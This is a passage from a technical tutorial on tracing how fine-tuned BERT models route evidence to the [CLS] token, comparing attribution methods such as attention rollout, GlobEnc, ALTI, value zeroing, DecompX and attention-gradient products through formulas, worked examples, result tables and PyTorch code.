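In *How Does BERT Rerank Passages?*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues studied a BERT-large model fine-tuned to judge whether a passage answers a search query. They mixed random noise into the hidden states after a chosen layer and learned how much noise each number could take while the prediction stayed correct. A token's score is the amount of information from its hidden state that has to get through the noise. They repeated this for all 24 layers on 1,000 queries, each with a relevant passage.

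The score of [CLS] fell over layers 1 to 7, fluctuated up to layer 16 and then rose, becoming the highest of any token at layer 24. Scores from layer 16 best identified the words that mattered, since removing the words with the highest scores at that layer lowered the predicted relevance fastest. The evidence at that layer was apparently still spread over the word positions.

Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, traced the route in more detail in three models fine-tuned for the same task: MiniLM and MonoBERT-base, with 12 layers each, and MonoBERT-large, with 24. They divided the input into [CLS], the query, the passage and the two [SEP] tokens, and used two methods to find which transfers of information between these parts the prediction depended on. One method used gradients, and the other learned masks that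 blocked as much attention as possible while preserving the output. The masks caused no statistically significant loss in ranking quality.

Both methods pointed to three stages. In the early and middle layers, tokens exchange information within and between the query and the passage. Later, the important transfers go mostly to the query tokens, as in MiniLM's ninth and tenth layers. The information moves to [CLS] only in the last few layers.

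The last stage takes one to three layers in MiniLM and draws mostly on the query positions. In the two MonoBERT models, it takes more layers and draws on both the query and the passage. In MonoBERT-large, the transfer from [CLS] to itself also matters in the final layer on some datasets, which suggests that the model is still processing the evidence after collecting it.

Suppose the query asks for the pH of water, and the strongest last-layer link in MiniLM runs from [CLS] to "ph" in the query. That link may carry information about a match the model found in the passage, but a trace that stops there would attribute the prediction to the query alone. If [CLS] holds little evidence before the last few layers, its own attention rows in the lower layers probably matter little to the prediction, although rollout treats them like all the others.

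Ranking depends on matching two texts, so a sentiment classifier could collect evidence differently. Even the three rankers, all trained for the same task, differ in how long the last stage takes.

### What a link to [SEP] may carry

In the example, [CLS] gives [SEP] a weight of .3 in layer 2. A link to [SEP] may stand for the whole text, though most users would dismiss it because [SEP] is not a word. Pascual and colleagues looked at heads that put most of their weight on [SEP] and [CLS], and found that the contributions from the input came from all over the text. They concluded that BERT stores general context at [SEP], and that other positions collect it from there in the middle layers. In the example, after six repeats of the two layers, "not" and "good" together supply .44 of the state at [SEP].

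The evidence is a set of maps for a few randomly chosen examples in a pre-trained model. The maps show that the state at [SEP] depends on the whole text, but they don't show that a classifier uses the information in that state.

Vast and colleagues found that [SEP] did not hold useful information in their fine-tuned rankers. Attention towards [SEP] appeared important in the two MonoBERT models. But if [SEP] held useful information, the feed-forward blocks should also be important at its position in later layers, and they weren't. Vast and colleagues conclude that [SEP] mainly absorbs attention that would otherwise go elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues' result was in between, with the importance of [SEP] rising up to layer 16 and then dropping.

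So a large weight on [SEP] doesn't by itself show that [CLS] is drawing on the whole text. It can also mean almost nothing, especially if the value vector at [SEP] is short.

Ordinary tokens can carry information about the rest of the sentence too. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, trained small classifiers to detect properties of a sentence from the average of its hidden states in pre-trained BERT-base, leaving out [CLS]. They used gradients to find which positions the classifiers relied on. In the higher layers, these were mainly [SEP] and the full stop for sentence length. Accuracy on length fell from .91 in the first layer to .44 in the last, which supports the view that most positions lose their positional information.

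For another task, they reversed the two halves of sentences such as "the glass broke and I cut myself". The state at "and" changed considerably, while the states of the other words hardly changed. A link to "and" in a deep layer may therefore carry information about the order of events, though a user who sees only the word would probably dismiss the link as wasted attention. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) tries to use such information by adding states from other tokens and layers to the [CLS] state that BERT classifies from.

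### Labelling the links

A trace from [CLS] should continue to the input layer, and a user should report scores only for input tokens. Even in layer 1, attention mixes information from other positions into the attending position's state, and in any later layer a link connects two positions rather than two words. A user can safely say that the strongest link in the example is the weight of .5 that [CLS] gives to the state at position 2, counting from 0. Saying that "[CLS] attended to 'good'" could mislead readers about which word mattered.

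If an intermediate state looks important, one can compute what went into it. This code applies Hidden Token Attribution to the fine-tuned model loaded earlier, for a single text without padding:

```python
ids = tokenizer(text, return_tensors="pt")["input_ids"]
E = model.get_input_embeddings()(ids).detach()

def state(e, layer=11, pos=8):        # the state to examine
    out = model(inputs_embeds=e, output_hidden_states=True)
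    return out.hidden_states[layer][0, pos]

J = torch.autograd.functional.jacobian(state, E)
size = J.pow(2).sum(dim=(0, 1, 3)).sqrt()    # one size per input token
share = size / size.sum()
```

In the review of Johanson's film, position 8 is "good", so `share` lists how much each of the eleven tokens contributed to the state that enters layer 12 at that position. The calculation needs 768 backward passes, one for each number in the state, so it is practical for a few states but slow for all of them.

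Setting `layer=12` and `pos=0` gives the contributions to the final [CLS] state. This traces the state back to the input without a threshold or an assumed residual share. However, it counts every change in the [CLS] state, including changes that don't affect the classifier's output.

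## Correcting attention weights for what each layer really adds

Traces built from attention weights often end at tokens with no obvious meaning. In the two-layer example, rollout gave [SEP] a higher score than either word, and when the layers were repeated six times, [SEP] had the highest score of any token. Clark and colleagues found the same tendency in pre-trained BERT-base. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP], compared with about 1/64 if attention had been spread evenly. Many heads in the early layers attended heavily to [CLS], and many in the last layers attended heavily to full stops and commas.

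A large attention weight contributes little if the vector it multiplies is short. Several methods therefore replace the weight on each link between tokens with an estimate of what that link adds to the next hidden state. These methods differ in how much of the layer they include in the estimate.

### Attention that does nothing

Softmax makes every row of weights sum to 1, even when a head has nothing useful to add at that position. Clark and colleagues suggested that the weight then goes to [SEP] as a "no-op", an operation that changes nothing. For example, in a layer 8 head that links direct objects to their verbs, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues also measured how much a small change in each attention weight would change BERT's error at predicting masked words. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, changing those weights would have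 very little effect on the error.

This evidence comes from a model without classification training. According to *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), [SEP] and [CLS] still get a lot of attention after fine-tuning, though how much depends on the task. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) examined a BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI and found a head that put nearly all its weight on [SEP], full stops and commas, where its value vectors were close to zero. In other texts, the same head kept much of its weight on those tokens but gave some to ordinary words, and so updated only part of the hidden states.

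Their explanation starts from the fact that softmax never outputs an exact zero. To get close to zero, the attention scores must be far apart, and training keeps pushing them further. This produces extreme values in the hidden states, and over 97% of those they recorded in layers 10 and 11 were at [SEP], full stops or commas. They then trained new BERT models with a "clipped" softmax that can reach zero:

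$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta - \gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(x) + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

With $\gamma = -.03$ and $\zeta = 1$, any weight below about .029 becomes exactly 0. The largest activation fell from about 735 to 20, and the model predicted masked words slightly better. This supports the no-op account more directly than attention maps can, because the extreme values mostly disappeared once the model had another way to leave a state unchanged.

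Researchers now call tokens that attract weight in this way attention sinks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes them in BERT, RoBERTa and decoders, and links the encoder cases to the same limitation of softmax. *JTCSE* (2025) reports that in the deeper layers of BERT-like sentence encoders, [SEP] and final punctuation draw attention away from [CLS], which hurts models that use the [CLS] state to represent the sentence. In decoders the sink is usually the first token, and *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that the sink keeps the hidden states from mixing too much.

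### Weight times vector length

The correction proposed by Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, uses the fact that each head's output is a sum of weights multiplied by vectors:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $b^V$ is a learned bias that the head adds to every value vector. Position $j$ contributes the vector $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, so Kobayashi and colleagues measure its length, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, instead of the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ alone.

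*One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows why short vectors produce a near no-op. The length of a sum can't exceed the sum of the lengths, so

$$\lVert y_i \rVert \le \sum_j \alpha_{ij} \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

If a head puts 0.9 of its attention weight on a vector of length 0.1 and the remaining 0.1 on vectors of length 1, its output has length at most 0.19.

To apply this to the example, let the transformed value vectors have lengths of .5 for [CLS], 1 for each word and .2 for [SEP]. The [CLS] row of layer 2 becomes:

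| | [CLS] | not | good | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight** | .10 | .10 | .50 | .30 |
| **Vector length** | .5 | 1 | 1 | .2 |
| **Product** | .05 | .10 | .50 | .06 |
| **Share of the total** | .07 | .14 | .70 | .08 |

The share of [SEP] falls from .30 to .08. Most of that difference goes to "good", so this step alone doesn't raise the share of "not" much.

Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia sequences, averaging 122 tokens, through pre-trained BERT-base. For [SEP], attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −.69, so heads tended to give it more weight where its vector was shorter. The correlation was −.34 for [CLS], −.25 for commas and full stops, and −.06 for all other tokens. Measured by weight times vector length, the special tokens and punctuation generally contributed little. In one head of layer 2, vector lengths ranged from .96 to 12.66, so tokens with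 equal weights can contribute very different amounts even within a head.

Common words also tend to have short vectors. A word's frequency rank correlated with its vector length at .75, but with its attention weight at only .06. The correction therefore lowers the scores of words like "the", which is usually helpful. It may also lower the score of "not", which is common but can decide a sentiment label.

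To combine the twelve heads, one should first add the vectors that a position contributes through all of them, then measure the length of the sum. Converting each head's products into shares and then averaging the shares would count a head that adds almost nothing as much as one that adds a lot.

### Short vectors can still carry context

Pascual and colleagues found that the state at [SEP] depends on words from all over the text. This is compatible with [SEP] having a short value vector, because a state can collect context that few heads pass on. Pascual and colleagues measured what goes into the state at [SEP], while Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much passes from it to other positions.

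A short vector can also make up most of a small update. Suppose a head puts .9 of its weight on [SEP], whose vector has length .2, and the other .1 on words whose vectors have length 1. Weight times length is .18 for [SEP] and .10 for the words, so [SEP] accounts for 64% of a total of only .28. Twelve heads over several layers could move a fair amount of context through such small updates.

The correction also weakens an argument against the idea that [SEP] stores context. Clark and colleagues doubted this idea because a position that summarised the text should attend broadly, but the [SEP] positions gave over 90% of their attention to [SEP] tokens. By the same arithmetic, the remaining 10% could supply about a third of what attention adds at those positions. In layer 1 of the example, the share that [SEP] draws from itself drops from .70 to .36 when vector lengths are included.

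Measuring a vector's length also leaves out its direction. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the value vectors of sinks in five decoders were typically 3 to 10 times shorter than average but pointed in a distinctive direction. *Attention Sinks* (2025) proves that in a small constructed model, attention to [SEP] can add a "tag" to certain tokens, which the next layer can use to select them.

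So it is better to scale the links to [SEP] down than to delete them.

### The residual connection, measured

Vector length corrects the attention part of the layer but still leaves out the residual connection. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, add it along with the first layer normalisation. The residual is easy to include, because it adds $x_i$ to the part that position $i$ contributes to itself. Normalisation looks harder, since it divides by the standard deviation of the whole sum. But for a given text that standard deviation is just a number, so each part can be normalised separately. If $y = \sum_j y_j$ is the vector before normalisation, then

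$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j g_y(y_j) + \beta, \qquad g_y(y_j) = \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma$$

where $m$ is the mean of a vector's numbers, $s(y)$ is the standard deviation for the whole sum, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift, and $\odot$ multiplies number by number. The split is exact.

They then compare what a position receives from others with what it keeps. The mixing ratio is the length of the vector from all other positions, divided by that length plus the length of the position's own part:

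$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \tilde x_{i \leftarrow \mathrm{context}} \rVert}{\lVert \tilde x_{i \leftarrow \mathrm{context}} \rVert + \lVert \tilde x_{i \leftarrow i} \rVert}$$

The average over the Wikipedia texts depends heavily on what one includes:

| Included in the measure | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| **Attention weights only** | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| **Attention by vector length** | 85.2% | 84.4% |
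| **Weights, with half for the residual (rollout)** | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| **Vector length, with the actual residual** | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| **The same, with the first normalisation** | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Rollout therefore assumes about two and a half times as much mixing per layer as Kobayashi and colleagues measured. The mixing ratio varies a lot between tokens, from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base. It tends to be higher in earlier layers and is lower in BERT-large (15%) than in a very small BERT (37%). Kobayashi and colleagues saw similar trends on film reviews, news and MNLI, but none of their models had been fine-tuned.

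With a residual share of about .81, the rows of a trace converge much more slowly than with the share that rollout assumes. This fits Brunner and colleagues' finding that deep states stay fairly distinct.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) objects that the residual dominates this ratio and that the residual vector already contains context from earlier layers. This is a good reason not to read 18.8% as the amount of context in a state. The objection matters less for a trace, which follows the residual vector down through the earlier layers and so accounts for the context added there.

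The example shows how the two corrections interact. The table uses the same invented vector lengths in both layers, and its last row gives each position 19% from the others and 81% from itself:

| | [CLS] | not | good | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights, no residual** | .13 | .39 | .16 | .32 |
| **Weight × length, no residual** | .09 | .61 | .23 | .07 |
| **Weight × length, residual at half** | .39 | .24 | .29 | .08 |
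| **Weight × length, mixing ratio of .19** | .66 | .10 | .18 | .06 |

When attention weights are corrected for vector length, [SEP] stays below .1 for any residual value. But the order of "not" and "good" still depends on that value, and a realistic one puts "good" ahead of "not".

### Adding the second normalisation

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, extend the decomposition to the end of the layer and combine the layers by rollout. Since the feed-forward block isn't linear, they leave out its direct output and send each part through the second residual connection alone:

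$$\tilde x_{i \leftarrow j} \approx g_{\tilde z_i^+}(\tilde z_{i \leftarrow j})$$

Here $\tilde z_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the part of the first normalisation's output that comes from position $j$, and $\tilde z_i^+$ is the full vector that enters the second normalisation. The feed-forward block still affects the result a little, through the standard deviation of that full vector. The lengths $\lVert \tilde x_{i \leftarrow j} \rVert$ form one matrix per layer, and GlobEnc multiplies these matrices without adding $I$ because they already include the residual.

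The table gives the average rank correlations between the final [CLS] row and saliency scores for fine-tuned BERT-base models. Saliency scores are computed by multiplying each input vector by the gradient of the correct class's score. HateXplain is a hate speech dataset.

| Matrices multiplied | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights, no residual** | −.11 | −.06 | .12 |
| **Weights, residual at half (plain rollout)** | −.24 | −.05 | .13 |
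| **Weights, measured residual** | .19 | .27 | .53 |
| **Vector lengths, no residual** | .44 | .47 | .43 |
| **Vector lengths, residual at half** | .48 | .55 | .48 |
| **Vector lengths, actual residual** | .73 | .75 | .66 |
| **The same, with first normalisation** | −.21 | −.06 | .08 |
| **With both normalisations (GlobEnc)** | .77 | .78 | .72 |

Correcting only the residual share raises plain rollout from −.24 to .19 on film reviews, and using vector lengths as well raises it to .73. Adding the first normalisation then makes the result much worse, and adding the second restores it. Modarressi and colleagues traced this to a few dimensions where the normalisations' learned scales are extreme. The two sets of scales tend to work in opposite directions, so including only the first leaves a distortion that the second would mostly cancel.

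The row without either normalisation comes close to the full method and is simple to compute. This code builds its matrices for the fine-tuned model loaded earlier, for one text without padding:

```python
def contributions(l):
    att = model.bert.encoder.layer[l].attention
    x = out.hidden_states[l][0]                    # states entering the layer
    v = att.self.value(x).view(-1, 12, 64)         # token, head, 64
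    W = att.output.dense.weight.view(768, 12, 64)
    f = torch.einsum("jhd,ohd->hjo", v, W)         # transformed value vectors
    parts = torch.einsum("hij,hjo->ijo", out.attentions[l][0], f)
    n = torch.arange(len(x))
    parts[n, n] += x                               # residual connection
    size = parts.norm(dim=-1)
    return size / size.sum(-1, keepdim=True)       # rows sum to 1

with torch.no_grad():
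    out = model(**batch, output_attentions=True, output_hidden_states=True)
    M = torch.stack([contributions(l) for l in range(12)])
```

`M` can replace the averaged attention matrices in the rollout loop, with `r = 0`.

GlobEnc's main test measures agreement with gradient-based attribution, so a high correlation shows faithfulness only as far as the gradients are faithful. The results are useful mainly for comparing rows of the table, because every row uses the same reference.

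### Distance to the output

Measuring length treats a vector that helps to form the output the same as one that other vectors cancel. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, measure instead how close each part lies to the attention block's output. Their method is called ALTI, for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions. Write $y_i$ for the block's output after the first normalisation and $T_i(x_j)$ for the part from position $j$. The contribution is

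$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k) \rVert_1\big)}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's numbers. They chose this measure because ordinary length squares the numbers and so gives a few extreme dimensions too much influence. A part gets no credit if it is at least as far from the output as the zero vector is. Rollout then multiplies the matrices of all layers.

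To show how the two measures differ, the example also needs directions for the vectors. Suppose the [CLS] state entering layer 2 has length 2, the vectors of the four tokens lie along separate axes, and there is no normalisation. The parts then have lengths of 2.05, .10, .50 and .06, and both measures give the same shares: .76 for [CLS], .04 for "not", .18 for "good" and .02 for [SEP]. If the vector from "not" instead points directly against the one from "good", the lengths stay the same, but ALTI gives "not" 0 on this link and lowers "good" to .12. This is reasonable for measuring what the output resembles, but it is a drawback for negation, where a word may matter because it cancels part of another word's vector.

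For their main test, Ferrando and colleagues removed up to half of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability at several removal levels. This average is called comprehensiveness, and higher is better. The first three datasets contain reviews, and the last tests whether BERT can predict if a masked verb is singular or plural.

| | SST-2 | Yelp | IMDB | Verb number |
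|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain rollout** | .074 | .076 | .090 | .108 |
| **GlobEnc** | .174 | .118 | .207 | .251 |
| **Best gradient method** | .223 | .111 | .214 | .317 |
| **ALTI** | .317 | .255 | .308 | .372 |

ALTI also came first or tied for first in tests that kept only the highest-scoring tokens and measured how much the prediction changed. Across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights, its scores were more consistent than those of the gradient methods.

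Most of the gain comes from measuring distance rather than from the choice of norm. On SST-2, ALTI with straight-line distance scored .300, while multiplying matrices of vector lengths scored .134. Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the second normalisation to ALTI made almost no difference, although it was essential for GlobEnc. GlobEnc probably needs it to undo a distortion that affects lengths much more than distances.

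ALTI still leaves out the feed-forward block and the classifier, so its scores are the same for every class.

### Removing one value vector

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* includes the feed-forward block by running it. Its method, value zeroing, sets the value vector of one position $j$ to zero in every head of a layer, recomputes the layer's output at position $i$, and compares it with the original output:

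$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde x_i^{\neg j},\ \tilde x_i\big)$$

The method leaves the keys and queries unchanged, so the attention weights stay the same. It also leaves the residual connection unchanged. Removing the whole hidden state would also change the attention pattern, so the score would mix two effects. The method then rescales each row to sum to 1 and combines the layers by rollout.

The example uses the same invented vectors as before, each along a separate axis, with no feed-forward block. Removing "good" changes the output by a cosine distance of .028, removing "not" by .001 and removing [SEP] by .0004. After rescaling, "good" gets .95, "not" .04 and [SEP] .01. For small, perpendicular parts, cosine distance grows with the square of the length, so a part five times as long scores about 25 times as high. [CLS] gets almost nothing because the residual connection still carries its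 state. The score therefore measures only what moves through attention, and multiplying these matrices can underestimate how much of its own state a position keeps.

The main test used sentences in which one cue word determines the form of a masked word. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne," for example, "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does." BERT chose the right form 96% of the time before fine-tuning and 99% after. At nearly every layer, value zeroing gave the cue a larger share of the total score than the other context-mixing measures did, while raw attention gave it a smaller share than random scores would. Value zeroing also agreed best with how easily a small classifier could read the grammatical number from each layer's state.

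For complete traces, the paper used rank correlations with blank-out scores:

| | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw attention weights** | −.10 | −.07 |
| **Weight × length** | .19 | .14 |
| **GlobEnc** | −.01 | −.09 |
| **ALTI** | .17 | .19 |
| **Value zeroing** | .26 | .31 |

Value zeroing has the highest correlation, but .31 is still weak. These traces also start from [MASK] rather than [CLS], so they provide little direct evidence about classification. GlobEnc's correlation is near zero here but was .77 against gradients on film reviews, which suggests that the ranking of methods depends on the task and on the reference scores.

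### Carrying the vectors to the classifier

GlobEnc, ALTI and value zeroing all reduce each link to one positive number before combining the layers, which discards the link's direction. In the rollout of the example, "not" contributes .075 to [CLS] through the position of "good" and .0375 through its own position, and rollout adds these to get .1125. If the layers had reversed one of these contributions, the two would partly cancel and leave .0375.

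Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by carrying the vectors themselves through the model. They write each hidden state as a sum of parts, one for each input token $k$:

$$x_i^{l} = \sum_k x_{i \Leftarrow k}^{l}$$

At the input, each state has only its own token's part. Every attention head then mixes the parts with its observed weights:

$$z_{i \Leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^h_{ij}\, x_{j \Leftarrow k}\, W^h_V W^h_O$$

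The residual connection adds the position's existing parts, and the normalisations can be split as before. Biases don't belong to any token, so DecompX divides each bias among the parts, giving more to parts that are longer and more closely aligned with it.

For the feed-forward block, DecompX replaces the activation function with a straight line through the origin. If $\zeta$ is the number that enters GELU, the slope is

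$$\theta = \frac{\mathrm{GELU}(\zeta)}{\zeta}$$

and every token's part of $\zeta$ gets multiplied by the same $\theta$. The parts still add up to the model's actual output. The pooling layer and the classifier work the same way, so the final result is one signed number per token and class, and these numbers sum to the class score:

$$y_c = \sum_k y_{c \Leftarrow k}$$

In the example, suppose that the layers pass vectors on unchanged and the residual share is half. The final [CLS] state then contains .1475 of the input vector for "not" and .19 of the input vector for "good". If a full "not" vector raises the classifier's score for the negative class by 2 and a full "good" vector lowers it by 1, "not" adds .295 to that score and "good" subtracts .19. No method that stops at the [CLS] state can show that the two words move the score in opposite directions.

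Modarressi and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring tokens with [MASK] and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability over all masking levels. Integrated gradients, one of the comparison methods, adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

| | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GlobEnc** | .307 | .498 | .342 | .401 |
| **GlobEnc with feed-forward block** | .326 | .533 | .354 | .406 |
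| **ALTI** | .416 | .515 | .355 | .469 |
| **Integrated gradients** | .340 | .579 | .381 | .445 |
| **DecompX without classifier** | .288 | .591 | .380 | .435 |
| **DecompX without feed-forward block** | .494 | .601 | .452 | .546 |
| **DecompX** | .627 | .703 | .453 | .612 |

DecompX performs best on all four datasets. On SST-2, keeping only the 10% of tokens it ranked highest lowered accuracy by 2.64 points from 92.89%, compared with a drop of 7.34 points for the next best vector-based method.

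The ablations show that much of this lead comes from the classifier. Without it, DecompX falls behind ALTI on SST-2 and HateXplain. A [CLS] state contains much that the classifier ignores, and measuring the length of each part counts all of it. Modarressi and colleagues argue that carrying vectors through the layers is better than multiplying matrices of lengths, and they support this by comparing DecompX without the classifier to GlobEnc plus the feed-forward block. DecompX does better on three datasets, but the extended GlobEnc does better on SST-2, .326 to .288.

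Leaving out the biases barely changes these results, and on SST-2 it raises the score slightly, to .635. But in the trace of one MNLI example, [SEP] received a disproportionately large score until the biases were included. The test couldn't detect this problem because it never masks special tokens.

DecompX's straight-line approximation of GELU divides up the output the model computed for a given text, but the parts don't necessarily predict how the output would change if a word were removed. Suppose "good" adds 3 to a number entering GELU and "not" subtracts 2. GELU turns the total of 1 into .84, so DecompX assigns about 2.52 to "good" and −1.68 to "not". Without "not", the output would be about 3.00, a rise of 2.16 rather than 1.68. DecompX also holds the attention weights fixed, as do all the other corrections here.

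This correction can need too much memory for long texts. For 512 tokens, storing one layer's parts as 32-bit numbers takes about 0.8 gigabytes, and the expanded vectors inside the feed-forward block take four times as much.

Later work has mostly extended these ideas to other models and uses. *DePass* (2025) also splits each state into one part per input token and carries the parts up to the output score, and can do the same for other model components. ALTI-Logit, described in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), measures contributions to the output score but still multiplies matrices to trace them across layers. It also doesn't trace the feed-forward blocks' contributions further back. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) uses GlobEnc and DecompX to decide which tokens to keep when shortening prompts for large language models.

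## Finding which words favoured the predicted class

Rollout can't show whether a word counted for or against a label. In the two-layer example, it scores "not" at .148 and "good" at .190, regardless of which label is being explained. The strongest-link trace, attention flow and the single-route scores have the same limitation, because they also use only attention weights.

A trace can only show whether a word counted for or against the predicted class if it takes the class score into account, as DecompX does. Most other methods that do this start at the class score and work back towards the words, usually with gradients.

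### Which score to start from

BERT's classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Logits are the better starting point because when the model is very confident, the gradient of the probability is close to zero for every word, however much the word matters. With two classes, if the predicted class's logit leads the other by 6, its probability is .9975, and a small change in the lead changes the probability by only about .0025 times as much. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) left out the final softmax for all but one of the methods they compared in *AttnLRP*.

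Explaining a single logit can also be misleading, because a word that adds 1 to both logits gets a positive score for each class without changing the probabilities. The tests in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* avoid this by explaining the difference between two logits.

### Attention times its gradient

The gradient of a class score $y_c$ with respect to an attention weight is the rate at which the score would rise if that weight grew slightly and the other weights in its layer stayed the same. Multiplying it by the weight gives an estimate of what the link contributes:

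$$P^h = A^h \odot \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^h}$$

For the example, we keep the assumptions used for DecompX, where a full "not" vector raises the negative logit by 2 and a full "good" vector lowers it by 1. We also assume that the special tokens have no effect and that the positive logit is the exact opposite of the negative one. The negative logit is then 2 × .1475 − .19 = .105.

The state at "good" after layer 1 contains .30 of "not" and .60 of "good". Their effects on the negative logit are +.60 and −.60, which cancel, so the link from [CLS] to this state has a gradient of zero:

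| Layer 2, [CLS] row | [CLS] | not | good | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attention weight** | .10 | .10 | .50 | .30 |
| **Gradient, negative class** | .025 | .70 | 0 | .025 |
| **Product** | .0025 | .07 | 0 | .0075 |

The largest attention weight gets no credit, and most of the credit goes to a link with a weight of .1. In layer 1 only the links to the two words have non-zero products:

| Layer 1, attending position | to not | to good |
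|---|---|---|
| **[CLS]** | .055 | −.0275 |
| **not** | .025 | −.005 |
| **good** | .150 | −.025 |
| **[SEP]** | .015 | −.0075 |
| **Sum** | .245 | −.065 |

The signs now show that "not" favoured the negative label and "good" counted against it. The sums are smaller in magnitude than the full contributions, .295 and −.19, because they leave out the part that passes through the residual connection in layer 1, which has no attention weight to multiply.

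These products reflect more than attention, because the gradient also depends on the value vectors, the feed-forward blocks and the classifier. In a real model, it also depends on how each state changes the attention weights in later layers. A high rank for a link in this kind of trace therefore does not show that BERT "attended strongly" to that position.

### Multiplying the weighted matrices

The products describe one layer at a time. A simple way to join the layers comes from Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, published in 2021. They set negative products to zero, average the heads, and update a table $R$ that starts as the identity matrix:

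$$\bar A = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

The update runs from layer 1 to layer 12, and the [CLS] row of the final $R$ is the trace. Since $R + \bar A R = (I + \bar A)R$, this is rollout with different matrices. Generalized attention flow uses similar products as its capacities. For the fine-tuned model loaded earlier, and one text without padding, the code is:

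```python
out = model(**batch, output_attentions=True)      # no torch.no_grad() here
score = out.logits[0, target] - out.logits[0, other]
grads = torch.autograd.grad(score, out.attentions)

R = torch.eye(out.attentions[0].shape[-1])
for A, G in zip(out.attentions, grads):           # layer 1 first
    C = (A[0].detach() * G[0]).clamp(min=0).mean(dim=0)
    R = R + C @ R
trace = R[0]                                      # the [CLS] row
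```

It costs one forward pass and one backward pass. In the example, the single logits give:

| Class to explain | [CLS] | not | good | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Negative** | 1.003 | .127 | 0 | .008 |
| **Positive** | 1 | 0 | .028 | 0 |

The trace now depends on the class, but `clamp` sets negative values to zero. A word that counted against the label therefore gets the same score as a word that had no effect, and a user has to trace both classes to tell them apart. Removing `clamp` isn't a safe fix, because two negative links in a row would multiply to a positive score.

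A less obvious weakness of the rule is that it gives little weight to routes with two attention steps. These routes contribute only .002 of the .127 for "not", while routes with a single step contribute .055 from layer 1 and .07 from layer 2. Products of attention and gradients tend to be small, and multiplying two of them gives a much smaller value. Chefer and colleagues noticed how small the values were and rescaled them in models that join text and images through separate attention modules, but their rule for plain self-attention doesn't rescale them.

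The multiplication also counts the upper layers twice, because the gradient of a layer 1 link already includes everything between that link and the class score. In the example, the link from "good" to "not" has the largest product, .150. The rule multiplies it by the layer 2 product for "good", which is zero, so the link disappears from the trace. Adding up layer 1's products, as in the table above, would have kept it.

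Chefer and colleagues tested this version on image models and image-text models, so their paper has no direct evidence about BERT as a text classifier.

### Integrating over scaled attention

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so it can miss the importance of an attention weight whose effect has levelled off, a problem called saturation. Suppose a class score rises from 0 to 1 as an attention weight goes from 0 to 0.2, and then stays at 1. If the actual weight is 0.5, the gradient is zero and so is attention times gradient, although setting the weight to zero would lower the score by 1.

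Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, deal with it by scaling all the attention weights of one layer from zero up to their actual values and averaging the gradient on the way:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the model's output for the class. In the saturated case, the gradient is 5 for the first 40% of the path and 0 afterwards, so the link gets .5 × 5 × .4 = 1, the correct amount. Signs survive, and the scores in a layer add up to the difference between the output with the layer's attention and the output without it. In the example, the output is linear in each layer's weights, so the scores are the same as attention times gradient.

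The starting point is artificial, because BERT never runs with all of a layer's attention weights at zero. The path therefore passes through states that never occurred in training.

Hao and colleagues used 20 steps per layer, or 240 gradient calculations for BERT-base. This took about one second for a text of 128 tokens on a 2017-generation GPU. In one MNLI pair that BERT labelled a contradiction, links with [SEP] had large attention weights but almost no attribution. The links with the highest attribution scores were between "don't" in the first sentence and "I know" in the second.

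They also turn the scores into a tree, in four steps:

1. Add up each link's scores over the heads.
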